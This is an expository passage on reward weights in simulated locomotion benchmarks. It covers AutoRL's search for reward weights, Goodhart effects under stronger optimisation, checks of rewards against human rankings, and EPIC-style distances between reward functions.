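The method, AutoRL, adds a search for reward weights to an ordinary learning algorithm. The search chooses a set of weights for the reward components, and the algorithm trains an agent from scratch on the resulting reward. AutoRL then runs the trained agent and scores it on an objective the researchers chose, such as distance travelled. It uses all the weights and scores so far to choose the next weights. At the end, it returns the agent with the highest score.

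The first 100 sets of weights are random. After that, the program fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the scores so far. For any set of weights θ, the model gives a predicted score μ(θ) and an uncertainty σ(θ), which is larger for weights unlike any already tried. In the method by Srinivas and colleagues that the paper cites, the next weights are the ones that maximise

μ(θ) + κσ(θ)

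where κ is a positive number. Suppose the model predicts 20 metres for one set of weights, with an uncertainty of 1, and 17 metres for another, with an uncertainty of 3. With κ = 2 the totals are 22 and 23, so the search tries the less certain option. (The paper calls the method evolutionary, but this way of choosing weights involves no mutation or crossover.)

AutoRL began with wheeled robots. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) searched for weights on components such as the distance to a goal, collisions and a fixed penalty per step. They scored each agent by whether it reached the goal, or by how many waypoints it reached along a path. A yes-or-no score works badly for a humanoid that has to stand up, because it counts every agent that falls short as an equal failure. Few agents got near the full standing height of about 1.4 metres,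 and many stalled at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably after learning to sit up or rise to one knee. Faust and colleagues therefore scored the humanoid by its height and the other robots by the distance they travelled.

### Design of the experiment

The four tasks were Ant, Walker2d, HumanoidStandup and Humanoid, and the learning algorithms were SAC and PPO. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, and estimated each agent's score from 50 episodes. SAC agents trained for 2 million steps. PPO agents trained for about 20 million steps on Ant and Walker2d and 158 million on the two humanoid tasks. If all 1,000 PPO agents for Humanoid completed their training, the search simulated about 75 years of movement at the task's current time step.

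The researchers ran every search with two different objectives. One was the task metric, either distance or height. The other was the standard return with its default weights, so the search looked for training weights that produced a high score under the default ones.

The experiment compared AutoRL with two baselines, both trained on the default reward. The hand-tuned baseline also used default hyperparameters, settings of the learning algorithm such as the learning rate and the discount factor. For the other baseline, the same search software tuned the hyperparameters instead of the reward weights. AutoRL kept the default hyperparameters, with a discount factor of 0.99 for SAC and 0.995 for PPO.

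### Results on each objective

AutoRL beat hyperparameter tuning in 12 of 16 comparisons. With SAC, it did better on all four tasks, whether the objective was the task metric or the standard return. With PPO, it did better on Walker2d and Humanoid but not on Ant or HumanoidStandup, again for both objectives. AutoRL and hyperparameter tuning both beat the hand-tuned baseline.

The gains were fairly small on the simpler tasks and largest on Humanoid. When the objective was distance, the best SAC agent from AutoRL travelled 489 per cent farther than the best from hyperparameter tuning, or almost six times as far. Faust and colleagues also report a 64 per cent gain on Humanoid, apparently for PPO, though they do not name the algorithm there.

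The size of a 489% increase depends heavily on the baseline. It could mean 29 metres instead of 5, or 3 metres instead of half a metre, and the paper plots the distances without listing them. SAC's two million steps are also a short training run for Humanoid. PPO trained for about 80 times as many steps and gained much less from the new weights, which would make sense if good weights mainly speed up learning. But PPO and SAC differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

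In a few cases AutoRL's agents learned more slowly than the baselines and peaked late. Faust and colleagues suspect that the baselines had got stuck on a poor policy that the AutoRL agents escaped. Mania and colleagues found standing Humanoids that no small change could improve, which would fit this explanation.

Luck also raises the best score in any large search. Suppose the weights made no difference, and agents scored 3,000 on average with a standard deviation of 300. The best of 1,000 agents would still score about 3,970. Averaging over 50 episodes doesn't remove this effect, because it measures one trained agent more precisely but doesn't show whether the same weights would produce another agent as good. Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) note that researchers usually report the best value a search has found, in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, a survey that Faust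 co-wrote. They also warn that training varies so much between runs that even a perfect setup occasionally fails completely.

Picking the best of many trials biases the comparison with hyperparameter tuning less, because that baseline was picked the same way. Faust and colleagues also sorted all the Humanoid trials by score and found more high-scoring agents among those with tuned rewards, a difference that one lucky agent could not have produced. The comparison with the hand-tuned baseline is weaker, because they do not report how many hand-tuned agents they trained.

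### Raising the standard return by training on something else

It may seem odd that an agent trained on different weights can score higher under the default ones. With a perfect learner, this could not happen. Write J(π) for the standard return of a policy, w₀ for the default weights, and π_w for the policy that a perfect learner would find when trained with weights w. Since π_w₀ has the highest standard return of all policies,

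J(π_w) ≤ J(π_w₀) for every w

If an agent violates this inequality, training on the default weights did not reach the policy with the highest standard return. The result is therefore evidence about gradients. It doesn't show whether the highest-scoring policy is the right one for the intended task, because the objective was the standard return. Similarly, Reda and colleagues' walker did better on a test without a survival bonus when its training reward included one.

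The inequality assumes that the learner maximises the same undiscounted sum that the researchers score. Real learners discount future reward, and other weights can compensate for that. At a discount factor of 0.99, a Hopper that lunges and soon falls earns a discounted return of 317, while one that hops steadily earns 300. Even a perfect learner would therefore choose the lunge, and would score only 500 on the standard return. With a survival bonus of 2 during training, it would choose steady hopping and score 3,000. The standard return already ranks the two Hoppers correctly in this example, so reweighting only corrects for the discounting.

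The AutoRL agents used default discount factors, so some of their gain may have come from this kind of correction. But the hyperparameter search could change the discount factor and still did worse on most tasks, so discounting probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

### Scoring each policy on the other objective

To see whether the choice of objective mattered, Faust and colleagues scored the agents tuned for the task metric on the standard return, and vice versa. On most tasks the two groups performed similarly. This means that selecting agents by the standard return also selects agents that travel far. The paper concludes that a designer who specifies only "distance" can get policies of similar quality without balancing four weights by hand.

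Humanoid was the exception, because there the agents tuned for distance travelled farthest with both SAC and PPO. The default weights offer a likely reason. On Walker2d and Ant, staying upright for a step earns as much as moving at 1 m/s for that step, but on Humanoid it earns as much as moving at 4 m/s. A Humanoid that walks at 1.5 m/s for a full episode covers 22.5 metres and scores 6,875 before costs, while one that runs at 4 m/s and falls after 600 steps covers 36 metres and scores 6,000. The standard return therefore favours the walker, even though the runner goes farther. The paper does not report how long the real agents stayed up, so it is unknown whether they differed in this way. If they did, someone who wanted a steady gait might well prefer the agents that travelled less far.

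Agents that AutoRL tuned for the standard return scored highest on it in 13 of 16 conditions. The paper doesn't explain how four tasks and two algorithms give 16 conditions, but it names three cases that appear to be the exceptions, where an agent selected for something else scored higher: Walker2d and HumanoidStandup with SAC, and Ant with PPO. These exceptions show that luck still affects the results even after 1,000 trials, so small differences between the two objectives elsewhere may also be luck.

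### A humanoid that has to stand up

HumanoidStandup starts with the robot lying on the ground. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup* page, the robot should stand up and then stay standing. Its reward per step is

r = z / dt + 1 − 0.1 × ‖a‖² − impact cost

where z is the height of the torso in metres and dt is the duration of a step. Dividing by dt makes the first term look like an upward speed, but the code uses the whole height above the ground and not the change since the last step. The intermediate heights therefore do not cancel in the way that positions do in the forward component. A robot earns points for height on every step, and the total is proportional to its average height over the episode.

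The page gives dt as 0.05 seconds, which makes each metre of height worth 20 points per step. (If dt were 0.015 seconds, as it is for Humanoid, a metre would be worth about 67 points.) The control cost is at most 0.272 points per step, the value of 1.4 centimetres of height. Episodes always last 1,000 steps, so the constant 1 adds 1,000 points to every policy's score.

The videos of the SAC agents showed two different behaviours. The agent tuned for the standard return was the only one that stood up fully, but it fell over, got up again and repeated this in a loop. The agent tuned for height rose steadily to a position that Faust and colleagues describe in one place as just above kneeling and in another as a consistent crouch. Agents from hyperparameter tuning also ended in a crouch. (The main text of the paper attributes the loop to "Humanoid", but the appendix makes clear that it occurred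 in HumanoidStandup.)

The looping robot scores higher under the formula if it spends enough time on its feet. Suppose the crouching robot holds its torso at 0.75 metres, while the looping robot's torso alternates between 1.4 metres when standing and 0.2 metres on the ground. The looping robot then has the greater average height if it stands more than about 46 per cent of the time.

In the cross-evaluation, HumanoidStandup with SAC appears to be one of the three exceptions, so another agent beat the looping one on the standard return. It cannot have been the agent from hyperparameter tuning for the standard return, because AutoRL beat that agent on every SAC task. That leaves the agents tuned for height, which crouched. If this reading of the exceptions is right, a steady crouch earned a higher standard return than the loop. The loop would then be the result of an imperfect search, not an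 example of strange behaviour scoring higher on the standard return.

Neither robot completed the task. The looping one stood up but did not stay up, and the crouching one held its position but never stood. The crouch is clearly better for a physical robot, because repeated falls break things. A researcher who wanted to continue training might prefer the looping policy, since it lacks balance but can already get from the ground to full height, which is presumably the harder part to discover. The height metric does not settle which policy is better, because it is unclear from the paper whether it means the highest, final or average height. The loop wins if it means the highest point, but average height would rank policies almost exactly as the standard return does.

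### Reading the weights

For each search, the paper lists the weights that trained the best agent. These are the ones for Humanoid, rounded to three decimals:

| Component | SAC, standard return | SAC, distance | PPO, standard return | PPO, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.866 | 0.909 | 0.406 | 0.194 |
| Control cost | 0.550 | 0.991 | 0.324 | 0.491 |
| Impact cost | 0.319 | 0.340 | 0.352 | 0.844 |
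| Survival | 0.027 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.047 |

In all four columns, the survival weight is much smaller than the speed weight. How this difference translates into points depends on whether the weights multiply raw quantities, such as speed in metres per second, or terms that already contain the default weights. Faust and colleagues do not say which. Earlier work by Chiang and colleagues suggests raw quantities, because they chose weights between 0 and 1 and multiplied them directly with distances and collision signals. But Faust and colleagues' 2019 paper describes its reward as a "re-weighted standard reward", which suggests that the weights multiply the default terms.

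The values also suggest that the weights are multipliers. The best SAC weights for Walker2d's standard return were 0.197 for speed and 0.773 for control. As raw weights, these would subtract 1.16 points per step for running all six motors at half torque, as much as the robot would gain by moving at 5.9 m/s, so the reward would strongly favour keeping still. On Humanoid, a raw impact weight of 0.34 would subtract about 54,000 points for each step that a 400-newton robot spent standing on one foot, unless a cap applied. As multipliers, the same numbers give tiny penalties, as in the default reward.

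If the weights are multipliers and version 1 of the tasks had today's defaults, an unchanged reward would have equal weights on every component. Under those assumptions, the next table compares the weights on survival and speed, where 1 means the default ratio.

| Robot | SAC, standard return | SAC, distance | PPO, standard return | PPO, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
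| Walker2d | 0.07 | 1.02 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The ratio fell in 11 of the 12 searches. On Humanoid, the default weights reward a step spent upright as much as a step spent moving at 4 m/s, and the new weights reduce this equivalent speed to between 0.12 and 0.96 m/s. If the weights instead multiply raw quantities, the reduction on Humanoid is four times larger, so the direction of the change is the same under either interpretation.

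A smaller bonus makes it less risky for a standing robot to start walking. With the default weights, a Humanoid that starts to creep at 0.1 m/s loses return if it falls halfway through an episode more than about 5 per cent of the time. With the SAC weights for distance, read as multipliers, the limit is about 55 per cent. The search lowered the bonus, and Mania and colleagues made a similar change by removing it during training.

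Part of the benefit may have come from the size of the reward rather than the ratio between its weights. At 1 m/s, a Humanoid earns 6.25 points per step before penalties under the default weights, but only about 1.44 under the SAC weights for distance. SAC balances the reward against its own bonus for varied actions, so a smaller reward can encourage more exploration. The version that Faust and colleagues used adjusts this balance automatically, which should reduce the effect. They do not report a test of the default ratios at a smaller scale.

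The individual weights are less reliable than the overall pattern. The two SAC searches on Walker2d arrived at ratios of 0.07 and 1.02, yet agents tuned for the two objectives performed similarly on that robot. A wide range of weights therefore seems to produce similar scores. The problem is clearer on HumanoidStandup, where episodes never end early and the survival weight therefore cannot change the ranking of policies. A search must still return a number for a weight that hardly matters, and the four searches returned 0.86, 0.97, 0.50 and 0.02 for this one.

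### Later searches

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the 2019 searches. An exact replication would be awkward to run because the tasks are labeled version 1 in the figures, and the Farama Foundation no longer includes that version in Gymnasium.

The closest later study is *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, by Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024). They tuned three reward weights for the Ant and three for the Humanoid in Brax, another physics simulator, and scored the agents by distance travelled. They also tested a simulated lunar lander and a robot arm that wipes dirt off a table. They searched with DEHB, a method that trains many candidates briefly and then trains the promising ones for longer.

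Dierkes and colleagues guarded better against lucky runs. They averaged each candidate's score over three training runs and repeated every search five times. They then trained ten new agents with the winning settings and reported those agents' scores. A lucky score would probably not repeat under this procedure.

Tuning weights and hyperparameters together improved significantly on the baselines in two of the four environments and was competitive in the others. Dierkes and colleagues name Humanoid and the wiping task as examples where joint tuning can bring significant gains. This agrees with the 2019 finding that Humanoid has the most to gain from tuning, although here the gain comes from tuning both hyperparameters and weights.

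They also found that the best value of a weight often depends on the hyperparameters. This can happen with the survival bonus, because a bonus of 5 with a discount factor of 0.99 penalises a fall as much as a bonus of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.999. The 2019 experiment tuned weights and hyperparameters in separate searches, so it could compare the two approaches but could not find combinations that work only together.

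In some of their searches, Dierkes and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the distance from its average. A Humanoid that averages 30 metres with a standard deviation of 15 then scores 15, while one that averages 25 metres with a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. They report that this made the trained policies much more consistent, and that average performance was similar or better. Unlike plain distance, an objective like this would have penalized a Humanoid for sometimes running far and sometimes falling at once.

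More recent work has moved to models of commercial and research robots. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjusts the weights during training instead of searching for one fixed set. On a simulated Unitree B1, a four-legged robot, its method earned about as much of the main reward as training on that reward alone, while almost never violating its constraints. A statistical test found no significant difference in the main reward (p = 0.54), but that doesn't show that the two methods perform equally.

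*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an automated series of experiments on a four-legged robot that has to follow a commanded speed. Over successive rounds, the speed error fell from 0.38 to 0.263 and then stopped improving. Larger weights on the speed-tracking terms raised the total reward but made tracking worse. The paper also warns that total rewards are not comparable between configurations with different weights. A search that maximized total reward would have preferred the larger weights and produced a robot that followed its commands less well.

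*Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) compares search methods on the four-legged ANYmal-D and the two-legged Cassie, on flat and rough ground, with 72 candidate rewards per method. It scores every candidate by the robot's tracking error plus a penalty for falls, so a candidate cannot score better simply because its own reward is larger.

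## When the mismatch matters and how to measure it

Unlike the searches for better weights, most comparisons of algorithms use the standard return both to train policies and to score them. How much harm this does depends on what people use the score for. An engineer who wants to run the policy on a robot needs a good gait, while a researcher who only wants to know which of two algorithms is better may have no use for either policy after the comparison.

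### The case for a fixed formula

*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) distinguishes two uses of a simulator. An engineer with a particular robot tunes an algorithm in the simulator to get a controller. Researchers use it as a benchmark to test whether a method for finding policies works well, and the policies are by-products.

The reward weights don't have to be right for comparing algorithms. Two algorithms tested on Humanoid both get 5 points for each timestep the robot stays upright, so if that bonus is too large, it is equally large for both. An odd gait may even count in an algorithm's favour, since it suggests that the search found something its designers hadn't thought of and so couldn't have built in.

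A fixed formula is also practical because two laboratories get the same number from the same run, and scores from different years stay comparable as long as nobody changes the weights. Ant lost that comparability when its contact cost disappeared. Fixed weights also stop researchers from choosing weights that suit their own method. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody should adjust the definition of a problem to help a candidate solution. The standard return also often agrees with simpler measures. In the 2019 reward search, agents selected by standard return and agents selected by distance performed similarly on most tasks.

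However, the same formula can be harder for one type of algorithm than for another. On Swimmer, the gap between reinforcement learning and evolutionary methods came mostly from the discount factor. Knox and colleagues add that weights chosen by trial and error favour the algorithm that the designers used while choosing them. All eight groups of self-driving car researchers who described their design process to them had adjusted the reward by hand until the agent behaved well. The locomotion weights may have been chosen in a similar way.

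The defence also assumes that the ranking carries over to other tasks, because few people need a simulated hopper for its own sake. Voelcker and colleagues turn this into a testable requirement: an algorithm that performs well on a benchmark should also perform well on other environments with similar objectives.

### Two versions of Hopper

Voelcker and colleagues tested it on two versions of Hopper. One is the OpenAI Gym version, with the reward described above, and the other is from the DeepMind Control Suite, a separate set of MuJoCo tasks. The Control Suite reward is between 0 and 1 per step, so the total for a 1,000-step episode is at most 1,000. A Hopper that topples over gets no reward, but the episode continues. To see how much early termination mattered, they also ran the Gym version with termination switched off.

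Three of the four algorithms learn from the reward. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of how the robot moves and use it in training. Each return curve is an average over 30 seeds.

| Version | SAC | MBPO | ALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | solves the task | level with SAC or better | level with SAC or better |
| Gym without early termination | about the same as before | struggles | about the same as before |
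| Control Suite | struggles | no reward | no reward |

Someone comparing the algorithms would choose one of the model-based methods on the Gym version but SAC on the Control Suite version. Chance is an unlikely explanation, given 30 seeds and two methods falling to zero. Early termination can explain part of MBPO's failure, but not ALM's failure or SAC's difficulties, since ALM and SAC both worked without it on the Gym robot.

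The remaining difference could come from the reward or from the body. The Control Suite's Hopper has an extra torso link, and so an extra joint to control. Training the Gym robot on the Control Suite's reward would separate the two causes, but Voelcker and colleagues do not report such a run. The algorithms also kept their published settings, which all came from work on the Gym version. Moderate tuning did not solve the problem for MBPO or ALM. Another model-based method, TD-MPC2, does well on the Control Suite's Hopper, so the problem isn't model-based learning in general.

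The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, learns without any task reward. It trains a robot to perform a set of "skills" that a second network can tell apart. In the original DIAYN work, the Gym version of the Hopper learned a variety of dynamic movements. On the Control Suite version, the Hopper went straight into one of several contorted poses and stayed there, because motionless poses are easy to tell apart. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that DIAYN needs early termination, which ends an episode when the robot falls, to behave as intended. Their evidence is pictures of 8 of the 20 skills from one run, without scores.

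These results weaken the claim that a Hopper score measures general skill at learning to hop. But they don't show that better weights would help. Even a Hopper reward that matched human judgement perfectly would still be one formula on one robot, and rankings based on it might carry over just as badly.

### How hard the learner searches

A wrong weight that does no harm with a weak learner can do harm with a strong one. Suppose, as before, that the HalfCheetah can run at any speed v with a squared effort of v²/4. Suppose also that the designers actually want a control weight of 0.8, but the benchmark uses 0.1.

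| Speed | Standard reward per step | Reward per step at the designers' weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 m/s | 2.34 | 1.25 |
| 4 m/s | 3.60 | 0.80 |
| 4.9 m/s | 4.30 | 0.10 |

Up to 2.5 m/s, everything that raises the score also improves the result. At higher speeds, the score keeps rising while the result gets worse, until all six motors are at full torque at 4.9 m/s. A researcher whose algorithm never exceeded 2 m/s would see no sign of this problem. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often tune a reward on short training runs and then train the final agent for longer, which would hide this kind of error until the end.

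Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when such a reversal happens. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They used small finite problems, such as mazes of up to 14 by 14 squares, where they could compute everything exactly. For each problem they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return ended below an earlier peak.

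Their explanation uses the visit counts from the theory of weighted sums. The attainable visit counts form a shape with flat sides, and a learner starts somewhere inside it. At first the learner can move straight in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This also raises the true return if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the learner reaches a flat side and has to slide along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true return. On each later stretch, the proxy rises less per unit of movement, and the risk of moving against the true reward grows.

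This picture leads to a stopping rule. If someone knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward)

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it also reduced the reward by 10 to 44 per cent on average, depending on the type of problem, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could start to fall. For the locomotion robots, θ is unknown. The 19.3 per cent figure comes from randomly drawn rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often hand-set weights fail.

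Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used larger simulations: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on a reward that represented the real goal. They varied the strength of the learner mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

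Five of the nine flawed rewards led to worse results as networks grew, and the type of flaw seems to matter. Four of the rewards had the right components with the wrong weights, and only one of these, which penalised lane changes too little, did harm. The other five measured the goal by a different quantity, left something out, or covered only part of the road, and four of them did harm. This comparison slightly understates the harm from wrong weights, because another of those rewards, in the Atari game, lowered the true reward with longer training rather than a larger network.

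In four of the five harmful cases, the change was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the program controlled cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all traffic. Smaller networks let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to brake. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped cars never joined the motorway. A researcher who had plotted results only for the smaller networks would have had no warning of this.

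The benchmarks have both wrong weights and missing components. Humanoid's bonus of 5 is a weighting flaw. The lack of any component for posture resembles the omission of political cost from the epidemic reward, an omission that did harm. The evidence only hints that missing components deserve more worry than wrong weights, because it covers nine cases and none involves a walking robot.

Bakshi and Bose (2026) used HalfCheetah and Hopper in *Goodhart in the Planner*, but their proxy was a reward that a neural network learned from crowd workers' choices between pairs of short clips. Their study shows what happens when stronger search optimises an imperfect reward on these robots. Because it treats the benchmark's own return as the truth, it doesn't test whether optimising that return harms the intended task.

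A planner controlled the robot, choosing actions by looking ahead in the simulator instead of training a policy. At each step it tried 256 noisy variations on a plan for the next 20 steps, scored them with the learned reward, and averaged them, giving higher scores more weight. A temperature setting determined how strongly the average favoured the best-scoring plans. The table gives the standard return over 200-step episodes for planning with the learned reward and with the standard reward.

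| Search | HalfCheetah, learned reward | HalfCheetah, standard reward | Hopper, learned reward | Hopper, standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average of the plans) | 233 | 233 | 418 | 418 |
| Gentle | 480 | 884 | 468 | 575 |
| Hard | 262 | 980 | 356 | 396 |

With the learned reward, the true return rose and then fell on both robots as the search got harder. On HalfCheetah the learned reward is fairly clearly the cause, since hard search with the standard reward kept improving the result. The cause is unclear on Hopper, because hard search also did worse than gentle search with the standard reward, and the drop was even larger than with the learned one. Bakshi and Bose explain that the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and so missed the falls that came later. Twenty steps last 0.16 seconds on Hopper. A short planning horizon can thus do the same kind of damage as heavy discounting,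 even when the planner's reward is the same one used to score the result.

### Checking whether people would agree with the ranking

Cross-evaluation on a task metric, as in the 2019 search, is the easiest test for a mismatch, because the simulator already tracks how far the robot went. But a metric can also miss the intended task, just as the reward can. A Humanoid that hops on one leg still covers ground, so measuring distance will not reveal the hopping.

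Knox and colleagues propose comparing the reward's ranking with people's judgement, which doesn't require training an agent. Someone picks two trajectories (records of complete episodes), one of which almost everyone would prefer, and calculates the return of each. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, the reward has a flaw. For self-driving cars, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both returns for nine published rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

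The check works equally well on Humanoid. The four episodes below are invented, and their returns exclude control and contact costs. The last column ranks them for someone who wants a robot that walks upright.

| Episode | Standard return | Distance | One person's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks upright at 1 m/s throughout | 6,250 | 15 m | 1 |
| Hops on one leg at 1.5 m/s throughout | 6,875 | 22.5 m | 2 |
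| Walks upright at 1 m/s, falls at step 700 | 4,375 | 10.5 m | 3 |
| Stands still throughout | 5,000 | 0 m | 4 |

Of the six pairs that the four episodes form, the standard return ranks four the same way the person does. It differs on the other two, ranking hopping above walking, and standing still above walking and then falling. Ranking by distance gets only the first of these two wrong.

Checking the weights shows which errors can be fixed by changing them. With a survival bonus of b, the robot that walks and falls earns 700 × (b + 1.25), and the one that stands still earns 1,000b. The walking robot earns more when b is below about 2.9, so a bonus of 1 or 2 would correct that pair. No bonus can put the walker above the hopper, because both receive it on every step and the hopper is faster, so correcting that pair requires a reward component for posture.

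People may also disagree about the right order. An owner who pays for repairs might rank standing still above falling, and the standard return would then be wrong only about the hopper. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend pairs on which people share a strong preference. They also point out that a wrongly ordered pair proves that a flaw exists but not that it is serious.

A common way to summarise agreement across many pairs is to subtract the number of pairs in disagreement from the number in agreement and divide by the total. This gives 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In the example, it is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 for the standard return and (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 for distance. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a similar measure of how well a reward's ranking matches a person's.

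The crowd labels that Bakshi and Bose used allow a rough version of the check on a larger scale. Across 2,000 pairs of clips for each robot, the labels agreed with the standard return on 73 per cent of the pairs for HalfCheetah and 64 per cent for Hopper. Bakshi and Bose count the rest as labelling errors, and many probably are, since some clips must have been nearly equal and people declared 10 to 15 per cent of the pairs a tie. But some workers may have preferred a slower robot with a better gait. One way to find out would be to look at pairs whose returns are far apart, because a person who rejects a clip that scored hundreds of points more has probably noticed something the formula leaves out.

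Knox and colleagues also describe a check for attitudes to risk. It needs a safe option, a successful gamble and a failed one, and asks at what chance of success p the gamble is worth exactly as much as the safe option:

return of safe option = p × (return of success) + (1 − p) × (return of failure)

On Humanoid, standing still is safe and earns 5,000 points. Running at 3 m/s earns 8,750 points over a full episode, but only 875 if the robot falls after 100 steps. Running and standing still therefore earn the same on average when the robot finishes 52 per cent of its runs without falling. A robot that falls this early in 45 per cent of its runs still has a higher average return than one that stands still. This may be fine in a simulator, where falls do no damage, but few owners of a real humanoid would accept it. The nine driving rewards did no better on this check. All of them gave driving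 a higher return than staying parked, even at a crash rate above Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If someone can write a second reward that describes the task better, the two formulas can be compared without training anything or asking anyone to judge episodes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance for this purpose called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores differences that cannot change which policy is best.

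The calculation has two steps. The first removes potential differences, the extra terms that leave the best policy unchanged. For a step from state s to s′ with action a, it replaces the reward R with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are randomly drawn states and A is a randomly drawn action. If R contains a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the average contains the same term with the opposite sign, and the two cancel. The second step takes a large sample of transitions, calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, and converts it into a distance:

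distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Two rewards that differ only in scale have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exactly opposite ones a distance of 1.

The result depends on which transitions are sampled. For example, the second step alone can be used to compare HalfCheetah's reward at control weights of 0.1 and 0.5. If speed and squared effort are uncorrelated in the sample and both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.93 and the distance is 0.18. If squared effort instead has a standard deviation of 2, the distance rises to 0.29, although neither reward formula has changed. If the sampled robots all used similar effort, the choice of weight would look unimportant.

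Gleave and colleagues built a reward to exploit this weakness. In a maze task, it matched the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal. Random movements rarely reached that spot, and an expert heading for the goal never went near it. The distance from the true reward was therefore only 0.017 when measured on random movements and 0.00005 on the expert's. Yet agents trained on this reward scored −30.4 on the true one, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Measuring on a mixture of random and expert movements raised the distance to 0.397 and revealed the mismatch.

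Bakshi and Bose found a similar gap between a learned reward's accuracy on ordinary checks and its accuracy on the states that a search visits. For a simulated arm that had to open a drawer, one learned reward ordered 88 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly, but its correlation with the true return over the planner's own candidate plans was only 0.07. The Hopper reward showed the opposite pattern, with a per-step correlation of only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's candidates. A comparison of rewards should therefore include the behaviour of the strongest learners available, because they are the most likely to reach states where the rewards differ.

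A small EPIC distance comes with a guarantee, but a loose one. Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is best for one reward loses at most

16 × K × (size of the other reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

when someone scores it on the other reward. K measures how well the sample covers the transitions that the best policies make, and it is never below 1. At γ = 0.99 the formula multiplies the distance by at least 1,600, while a robot's whole discounted return is only about 100 times its reward per step. The guarantee therefore rules out very little unless the distance is well below 0.06, and the 0.18 in the HalfCheetah example is too large to promise anything. *STARC* (2023) goes further and proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, which roughly means that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can attain.

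The angle that Karwowski and colleagues use belongs to the family of distances that *STARC* introduced as a replacement. It is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. But it also depends on how the environment behaves, so the same two reward formulas can be close on one robot and far apart on another. Computing it exactly requires a finite model. Exact EPIC has a similar limit. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that it needs access to every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. In larger environments, people rely on samples. Gleave and colleagues did this for hand-written rewards on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and report that EPIC was more reliable there than two simpler distances.

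All of these distances need a second formula to compare against. When the intended task is described only in words, a trusted policy can serve as the reference instead. Pan and colleagues compared the actions of new policies with those of a policy that people had approved, and flagged the ones that differed most. Each of their detectors failed on at least one task, rating a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50 per cent. This may be partly because a policy can also differ from the trusted one by being better.

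### Conditions that make a mismatch more harmful

Most of the evidence concerns other tasks or proxies, and only some comes from the standard rewards on the standard robots.

| Condition | When the mismatch matters more | Evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the score | Someone will use the policy, or will apply the ranking to other tasks | Voelcker and colleagues found that a ranking on one Hopper did not hold on another | Moderate. They used 30 seeds, but only one kind of robot, and its body changed along with the reward |
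| Task difficulty | The robot is hard to balance, so learners get stuck early | Faust and colleagues found the largest gains from new weights on Humanoid, and Dierkes and colleagues also saw significant gains there | Weak. Neither study varied difficulty alone, and Humanoid also has the largest survival bonus |
| Search strength | A learner is strong enough to pass the point where the score and the task part ways | Karwowski and colleagues saw drops in 19.3 per cent of small problems, Pan and colleagues saw harm from five of nine flawed rewards, and Bakshi and Bose saw a rise and fall on HalfCheetah | Strong for imperfect rewards in general, weak for the standard reward, which none of these studies tested against the intended task |
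| Conflict between components | Collecting one component means giving up another, such as balance against speed | Munn and colleagues gained more on tasks with more conflict, and Reda and colleagues' walker never stepped forward with a bonus of 5 | Moderate. The first result is a correlation over 13 tasks, and the second comes from one robot and three bonus values |
| Transfer to hardware | The real robot slips, shakes or breaks in ways the simulator leaves out | Gleave and colleagues describe two maze rewards with the same best policy on firm ground and different ones on slippery ground, and Jackson and Channon's similar-scoring humanoids differed under motor noise | Weak. Both results come from simulations, and neither study tried a benchmark gait on a real robot |

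## Alternatives to a fixed weighted sum

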